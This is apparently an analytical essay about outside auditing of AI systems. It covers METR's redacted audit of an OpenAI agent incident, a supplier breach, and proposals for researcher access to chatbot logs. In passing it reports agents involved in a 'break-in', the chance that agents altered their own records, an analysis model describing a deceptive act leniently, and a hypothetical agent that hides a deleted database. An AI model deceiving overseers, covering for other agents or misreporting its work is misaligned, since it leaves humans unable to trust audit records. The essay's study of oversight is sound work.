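OpenAI could strike any non-public information from METR's report, except the general scope and terms of the work. It removed material over several rounds of drafts in August. METR's private version quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of them in the public version. METR paraphrased some of the rest and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some figures and details of how it trained the main model.

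METR kept one useful protection, a statement at the top of its report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. Readers can't see what was removed, but they know that the people who did see it thought the conclusions still held.

OpenAI also commented on emphasis and tone, and METR made changes in response. METR acknowledges that it knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that such considerations affected "judgment calls" in drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. Whatever the contract allows, an auditor can't be fully independent if it needs an invitation to return.

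### How an incomplete set of records misled METR

METR began with transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and at first could not tell how much was missing. To find out, it picked messages at random and tried to trace each to the transcript of the agent that wrote it.

| Visit | Transcripts METR had | Estimated coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | about 80, then about 280 | unknown |
| 5–6 August | about 285 | roughly 30% of messages about the break-in |
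| 15–16 August | about 1,300 | just over 90% of all relevant messages |

After the second visit, METR warned in its draft that it might have missed important events. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample, got the 30% figure, and invited METR back.

The third visit changed the account substantially. On that visit, for example, METR learned that a recurring term it had taken for a project stage was an agent's name. With a nearly complete set of records, it could see who had written and read each message, and so work out the order of events. If the work had ended after the two days originally planned, METR would have published a much weaker report, even though all the records behind it were genuine.

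In the final test, METR traced 99 of 100 messages to an agent in its set, though for six of them it couldn't find the exact action that produced the message. It concluded that its set included the agents behind "well over 95%" of the activity. The sample alone doesn't quite support that, since one miss in 100 is compatible with a true miss rate of around 5%.

METR could not rule out that agents had altered some of the records. It also didn't try to confirm OpenAI's own report on the incident, which it had not seen before publication.

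There was also too much text for any team to read. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. If the average were two million, 1,300 transcripts would hold about two billion words, which would take one person about 65 years to read full-time. METR therefore had AI agents do most of the reading and checked what it could by hand. In one early draft, an analysis agent missed a large amount of data, and nobody noticed for some time.

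The analysis agents ran mostly on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident. METR found no case of the model lying in its analysis but is not confident that it would have noticed such lying. Checking the same transcripts with another company's model might have helped, but OpenAI would have had to let that model process OpenAI's secrets.

### Why an auditor needs the raw records

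If an agent deletes a customer's database by mistake and then reports that the job is finished, a summary might read "The agent cleaned up the database and completed the task." Summaries tend to merge the deletion, the reasoning around it and the final report, but an auditor has to see all three, in that order, to decide whether the agent was careless or hid what it had done.

Minimum group sizes make this worse, because serious misbehaviour may occur in only a few records. If one agent in 100,000 does something alarming, Anthropic Insights would merge that run with a large group of ordinary ones or drop it.

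METR also found that the model writing a summary can be too lenient. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, it described a deceptive act without making clear that the act was deceptive, and a second analysis agent that METR had review the case suggested the first had been too harsh. METR could correct this only because it had the transcript. An auditor with only the two summaries would have seen that they disagreed about how bad the act was, but could not have learned that both were too lenient.

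Auditors don't necessarily need to read every customer's chats. METR needed complete records of one incident, which OpenAI found with a simple text search. In an incident involving customers, an auditor could likewise start with the runs where something went wrong, but those runs would contain the customers' files and messages. Removing names might also remove evidence of whose data the agent had touched.

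### When the recipient is breached

METR's arrangement has a security advantage. If the transcripts never left OpenAI, a thief who broke into METR would not have found them, whereas a recipient who holds a copy has to protect it for as long as it exists.

In November 2025, OpenAI disclosed a breach at Mixpanel, a supplier that measured how people used the website where developers manage their access to OpenAI's models. According to SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users’ account data* (2025), an attacker used a fraudulent text message to get into part of Mixpanel's systems and exported a set of customer data. Mixpanel discovered the breach on 9 November, according to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025). It gave OpenAI the affected data on 25 November, and OpenAI told the public the next day.

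The stolen data may have included users' names and email addresses, their approximate location (city, state and country), their browser and operating system, the websites that had referred them, and their user or organisation IDs. The attacker did not get chats, prompts, responses, API usage data, passwords, access keys, session tokens, payment details or government IDs. Most of those affected were developers. On 19 December OpenAI clarified that the breach also affected a limited number of ChatGPT users who had logged into the developer site or sent help requests.

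OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and tightened its requirements for other suppliers. Neither step could retrieve the data.

Mixpanel was a commercial supplier, not a research partner, and the breach was mild because OpenAI had never sent it any conversations. A breach at a university with a copy of 100,000 transcripts could expose far more. Mixpanel was also an attractive target because it held data for so many clients. It claims more than 11,000 corporate customers, according to *OpenAI Confirms Data Exposure After Mixpanel Breach* (Jungco, 2025).

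The ID numbers don't identify anyone on their own. But if OpenAI ever gave researchers a table that used the same numbers in place of names, anyone with the Mixpanel file could look up the names and email addresses of users who appear in both. Nothing suggests that OpenAI has done this, and it can easily avoid the problem by generating new random numbers for every research dataset.

### Six companies and their new auditors

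More outsiders may soon receive such records. On 3 December 2026, the White House announced that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The promise is voluntary, and Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

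The published commitments don't specify what the auditors may read. The companies also promised controls to ensure that models don't access computer systems "in unexpected ways", and an auditor can hardly judge such controls without seeing some agent logs. If the companies choose auditors with several AI clients, one break-in at an auditor could expose records from more than one client, as the break-in at Mixpanel did.

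Working on the company's premises, as METR did, would limit that danger. "Hire" presumably means that the company will pay its new auditors, unlike METR, which matters for their independence.

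## Proposals for structured access to AI usage data

Long before six AI companies promised to hire auditors, researchers were working out how much outsiders should see, an approach they called structured access. They began with access to AI models, and some of their ideas don't work when a company shares people's conversations.

### From models to conversations

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) proposes a middle course between publishing an AI model and keeping it secret. The developer keeps the model on its own servers and lets outsiders use it through an interface, without giving them a file they could copy. The developer can then set rules, watch for violations and withdraw access. For safety research, Shevlane suggested that an outsider could upload a program that analyses the model, and the developer would run it and send back the results.

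In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023), Bucknall and Trager asked what access researchers need. They reviewed published papers, interviewed 12 AI researchers and sorted access into five kinds: sampling a model's answers, training it further, inspecting its internals, changing them, and background information such as the training data. None of the five covers users' conversations. Seven interviewees, all academics, said that a lack of suitable access often decided which projects they pursued. Bucknall and Trager recommended research interfaces that give trusted people the minimum access their work requires.

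The principle of minimum access applies to conversations as well as to models. However, the method of letting people use a model without seeing its parameters does not carry over, because a researcher often has to read a transcript to learn from it. A company can't withdraw what the researcher has already read.

Shevlane thought that disclosing some facts and withholding others works well for factual information such as medical data. This suggests that sharing counts and summaries should work better for conversations than for models. The exception is a transcript that shows how to get around a safeguard. Shevlane argues that no partial version of such "how to" information allows only the beneficial uses.

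### The Center for Democracy and Technology's plan

*Grounding AI Policy* (Nicholas, 2024), a report for the American digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology, deals directly with chatbot conversations. When it came out in August 2024, no major AI company had publicly shared chat logs with outside researchers, so lawmakers were writing rules without knowing which harms were common. Nicholas gives the example of Google, which stopped its Gemini chatbot from answering questions about elections after a study found that chatbots often answered such questions incorrectly. Without knowing how many people asked Gemini about elections, nobody could tell whether the ban did more good than harm.

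Nicholas proposes three ways for outsiders to learn how people use AI products. Users could donate their own logs, which ensures real consent but produces a skewed sample. Companies could publish transparency reports on usage, which carry little privacy risk but let the company choose what to reveal. Companies could also share data directly with researchers, through clean rooms, differential privacy or queries that the company runs. Direct sharing would provide the most complete information, but Nicholas is unsure that any of these methods protects users well enough.

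The transparency reports would answer questions from outside experts in fields such as health, and would also describe the most common uses. Nicholas points out that the experts' questions can be hard to answer. After news that a chatbot gave dangerous advice about a disease, many people will ask it about that disease just to test it, and their chats may look the same as patients' chats in the log.

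The report makes six recommendations, which have had mixed success:

| Recommendation | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI companies build tools for donating logs | Partly met: users can export ChatGPT histories, but no large company appears to offer a dedicated donation tool |
| AI companies report on how people use their products | Partly met: several companies publish studies, mostly on questions they chose |
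| AI companies pilot data sharing with researchers | Met on a small scale by Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Social media platforms include AI information in research and export tools | Little visible progress |
| Lawmakers protect donation, including by scraping | The EU protects some scraping of public data; the main American bill expired |
| Lawmakers encourage usage reports for high-risk fields | Little visible progress in the US; in the EU, OpenAI must assess ChatGPT's systemic risks from 2027 |

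AI companies' usage studies are hard to compare. *Where can AI be used?* (2026) lists studies by Anthropic and OpenAI of about a million conversations each, and one by Microsoft of 200,000. Each company sorted the conversations with a different model and reported the results at a different level of detail, so a difference between two companies' results may come from how the conversations were sorted rather than from how people used AI.

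According to Guo in *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, Stanford researcher Anka Reuel complains that "there is no independent source to corroborate" such reports. Reuel co-leads the AI Observatory, which pools 24,521 conversations from seven existing datasets, all collected with users' consent. The conversations cover 52 models, an average of about 470 each, and none is more recent than 2025. The sample is large enough to cast doubt on a company's broad claims but too small to check its figures for rare events.

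### A study of people in suicidal crisis

A researcher might want to know how a chatbot answers people who are thinking of suicide. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar study, using the logs of 19 people whose chatbot use had caused psychological harm, according to the users or their families. A language model labelled all 391,562 messages and marked 81 as expressing suicidal thoughts or thoughts of self-harm. Two researchers read all 81 and kept 69. After such messages, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56% of cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in about 10%.

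Researchers have to read a reply together with the messages before it, because the same words may be fiction in one conversation and a plan in another. A single session may not be enough. In August 2026, the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit, argued that researchers need to follow an anonymised user over many sessions. It cited Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025. He started using ChatGPT for homework and over several months began to confide in it. The public knows how those conversations changed because his family sued. The center advised the family's lawyers, so it isn't neutral about the cause of his death, but researchers would need long records whoever was to blame.

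If data from such a study leaked, an employer or a former partner could learn that someone had considered suicide. The leak could also expose relatives whom the person had blamed or worried about.

### Data donation

In a donation study, users export their chat histories and give them to researchers. ChatGPT has an export function, and people in the EU have a legal right to a copy of their data. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) used that right to collect the histories of 300 people. The exported files can include the donor's phone number and uploaded documents, so the researchers required only the conversations and made the rest optional.

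*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) draws on by far the largest of these collections, with 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, recruited through a crowdwork platform. According to Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which shares its title with OpenAI's paper, a program in the donor's browser removes names and contact details before upload. The researchers won't publish the text, but other academics can apply for part of it under an agreement that forbids re-identification and redistribution.

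These donors have agreed to research in a way that ordinary chatbot users have not, and they can withdraw. Their consent is still incomplete, because they agree to research on how people use AI without knowing every question researchers will later ask. The same collection has also been used for *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), a study of health privacy risks. The consent form in *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) warns donors that the content of their chats could still breach confidentiality. Nicholas writes that donation raises few privacy concerns, but this overlooks the people donors mention, who have not consented.

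For the crisis study, the sample is the bigger weakness. If one user in a hundred has had a crisis conversation, a panel of 1,252 would include about 13 of them, assuming they donate as readily as everyone else. Researchers can recruit such users directly, as Moore and colleagues did through a support group and public announcements, but people whom a chatbot helped have little reason to answer a call about harm. The 10% figure therefore can't be a rate for all users. Even for people similar to those in the study, 69 messages are so few that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 20%, and the range is wider if a few people wrote most of the messages.

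Removing names gives little protection to some of the people who donated logs to Moore and colleagues, because several had told their stories to journalists and a reader could match a log to a news article. The researchers are not releasing the full logs, but they labeled them with a Google model, which presumably meant sending the text to Google.

The main advantage of donation is that no AI company can block publication. Moore and colleagues studied conversations that were mostly with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and their paper is highly critical even though OpenAI supported the work with a gift and free use of its models. A company can still make collection harder, as Facebook did when it disabled the NYU researchers' accounts. A legal right to export data protects against this better than a browser extension does.

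### Remote execution

In remote execution, researchers send their code to run where the data is held and receive only checked results, as in OpenSAFELY. OpenMined, a non-profit, has built free software called PySyft that lets companies do this on their own servers. The company reviews each program before running it, and the software adds noise to the results.

By November 2023, four outside researchers had used PySyft to query records from LinkedIn and the video site Dailymotion, according to the UK government's case study *OpenMined*. The LinkedIn data had about 70 million rows, according to OpenDP. In *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, Beers and Toner (2025) report one finding, that Dailymotion's algorithm did not disproportionately recommend highly suggestive videos.

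OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a later trial with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. A secure enclave is protected hardware that can prove which program it ran, so neither side has to reveal its secrets to the other. The trial tested GPT-2, an old public model, on a public set of biology questions. It showed that a company and a government body can share control of a test, but it involved no real secrets and no user logs.

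Beers and Toner say that the simpler arrangement would also work for chatbot logs, and that companies can no longer use privacy as a conclusive excuse for refusing access. The second claim is too strong, because a program that studies suicidal crisis in those logs has to interpret what people mean. The Dailymotion data was easier to analyze, since it listed each video's title, tags and how strongly the algorithm recommended it, which a program can easily count.

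Researchers who receive only counts can't correct a model's errors by reading the messages. Without reading them, Moore and colleagues would have reported 81 suicidal messages instead of 69. For violent thoughts, they would have reported 133 instead of 82, or 62% too many. They had also set a strict threshold to avoid false alarms, so the model may have missed people who used euphemisms, and a researcher with only a count couldn't find out how many.

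Noise makes rare events even harder to count. Suppose the logs contain 40 replies that encouraged self-harm, and the company allows a total epsilon of 1. If the researcher asks 50 questions about the same conversations and divides the epsilon equally among them, each answer gets noise of about 50, which is more than the 40 replies being counted.

Very little text should leak from this design if someone checks the code and the results properly. In the crisis study, the greater danger is that an undercount could persuade the public that a chatbot is safe and so put future users at risk. Even if the company has no say over the paper, it can refuse to run the program. Beers and Toner acknowledge this and want laws that compel companies to accept important projects. They also suggest that future versions could detect whether a company had deleted logs to improve its results.

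The Center for Humane Technology would like AI companies to build a shared system that lets researchers query their usage data. It would be modeled on the US Food and Drug Administration's Sentinel System, in which hospitals and insurers keep their records and send back only the answers to queries. Researchers could then put the same question to several companies, which isn't possible when each company studies only its own data.

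### Tiered access for auditors

A third design lets accredited auditors read raw records while everyone else gets aggregates. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out four levels of audit. At the lowest, auditors work for weeks or a few months and largely rely on what the company tells them. At the second, they gather direct evidence over several months and can catch a company that shows them only its best results. Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate that the lowest level costs $300,000 to $600,000 and the second $1 million or more. They consider the top two infeasible or very difficult today.

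Under the proposal, auditors would see the most sensitive material on the company's premises or on monitored devices. They would have a duty of confidentiality, be liable for breaches, and face professional penalties for mishandling information. They would also disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. An oversight body, modelled on the one that supervises American accounting firms, could revoke their accreditation. The company should not watch or influence the tests, and if it refuses access without good reason, the auditors should count that against it.

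Some of the contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR, and would benefit from more audits. But other proposals have similar features. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) proposes giving a company's general auditors access to its policies and finance records. Only technical specialists would see sensitive logs, in a clean room from which they could export nothing. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, also aims to balance access with security, and warns against letting security concerns get in the way of safety-critical work.

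These rules would protect a company's secrets better than its users' secrets, since users are not parties to the auditor's contract. Independence rules cover financial ties to the company, but an auditor who reads conversations should also have to declare any connection to the people in them, and stop reading if they recognise someone.

More access doesn't always make a better audit. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), Goyal, Cen and Ho simulated auditors with different resources. When the auditors measured whether a model treats two groups differently, more queries and computing power helped more than access to the model's internals. That access mattered most for detecting a developer who had substituted the model's answer to a different input. They suggest that auditors could sometimes accept more data or computing power in place of deeper access. However,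 they tested small classifiers and four language models, not user logs. More data or computing power seems a poor substitute for deeper access in the crisis study, where even a million counts can't replace reading the conversations.

An auditor could do that study best. They could search all the logs, read the conversations that the software flagged, and look for ones it missed. Reading unflagged conversations at random would be inefficient, because an auditor who reads 300 and finds no crisis can conclude only that fewer than about 1% of unflagged conversations involve one. That could still be 10,000 in a million. It would be better to read the conversations that scored just below the threshold for flagging.

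The auditor would also see more than anyone else, including the words of people who might still be in danger, so the contract should state whom the auditor must tell about them. If the records stay on the company's premises, the main risks are what the auditor remembers, writes down and quotes. The company might still try to weaken the report. OpenAI had the opportunity to do this when it removed passages from METR's report. Brundage and colleagues would let companies correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. They would also send the full report to the company's board and sometimes to a regulator, so that someone with power over the company could see what the public version left out.

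### Who should vet the researchers

All of these designs except donation require someone to decide which researchers get access. If the company decides, it can exclude researchers who are likely to criticize it. The Center for Humane Technology says that researchers currently need inside contacts even to ask for access, and may hesitate to publish unflattering results if they depend on the company's goodwill.

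Companies can fairly argue that they know the data best and would take much of the blame for a leak. They can also point to published criticism, such as Shao and colleagues' finding of friction in half of Claude conversations. But published criticism doesn't show which researchers a company chose not to invite, and a company can ignore a hostile applicant without leaving evidence. Nicholas would let companies vet researchers under public rules, with neutral third parties helping to approve projects. Companies would have no final say over papers and could not require researchers to keep their findings secret. OpenAI's Economic Research Exchange, which uses non-disclosure agreements and coordinates what researchers publish, appears not to meet these conditions.

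Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) asks policymakers to create an independently mediated programme. A university can also mediate access if it holds the data. Northeastern University keeps records from volunteers, including their web searches and the AI summaries they saw, in its own enclave. According to the National Internet Observatory's *For Researchers*, applicants need ethics training and an agreement signed by their institution. They must also be academics, which excludes journalists and most non-profits.

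The usual objection to a public body is that it would be slow. The record of the EU's national coordinators supports this, as they had approved none of the applications they received by mid-September 2026. Some of the delay comes from inexperience, and a public body could save time by vetting each researcher once and then reviewing only their new projects. Company programmes are not quick either. Anthropic's pilot, which had only three groups, took about six months to produce its first full paper.

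A public body might also become a new target for thieves. This is a serious objection to any central store, including the "secure repositories" in which Moore and colleagues want companies to share records of psychological harm. Thieves could use crisis conversations collected from several companies for blackmail. But the body that approves researchers doesn't have to hold any transcripts. An EU coordinator's files, for example, would contain researchers' applications rather than conversations.

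If the records stay at the company, the company can leave some out. METR discovered how much was missing from its first set only by tracing individual messages, and any outside panel would need the power to order similar checks. The panel would also need to be independent of the government, since officials can favour friendly researchers too, and some would like to read the conversations themselves.
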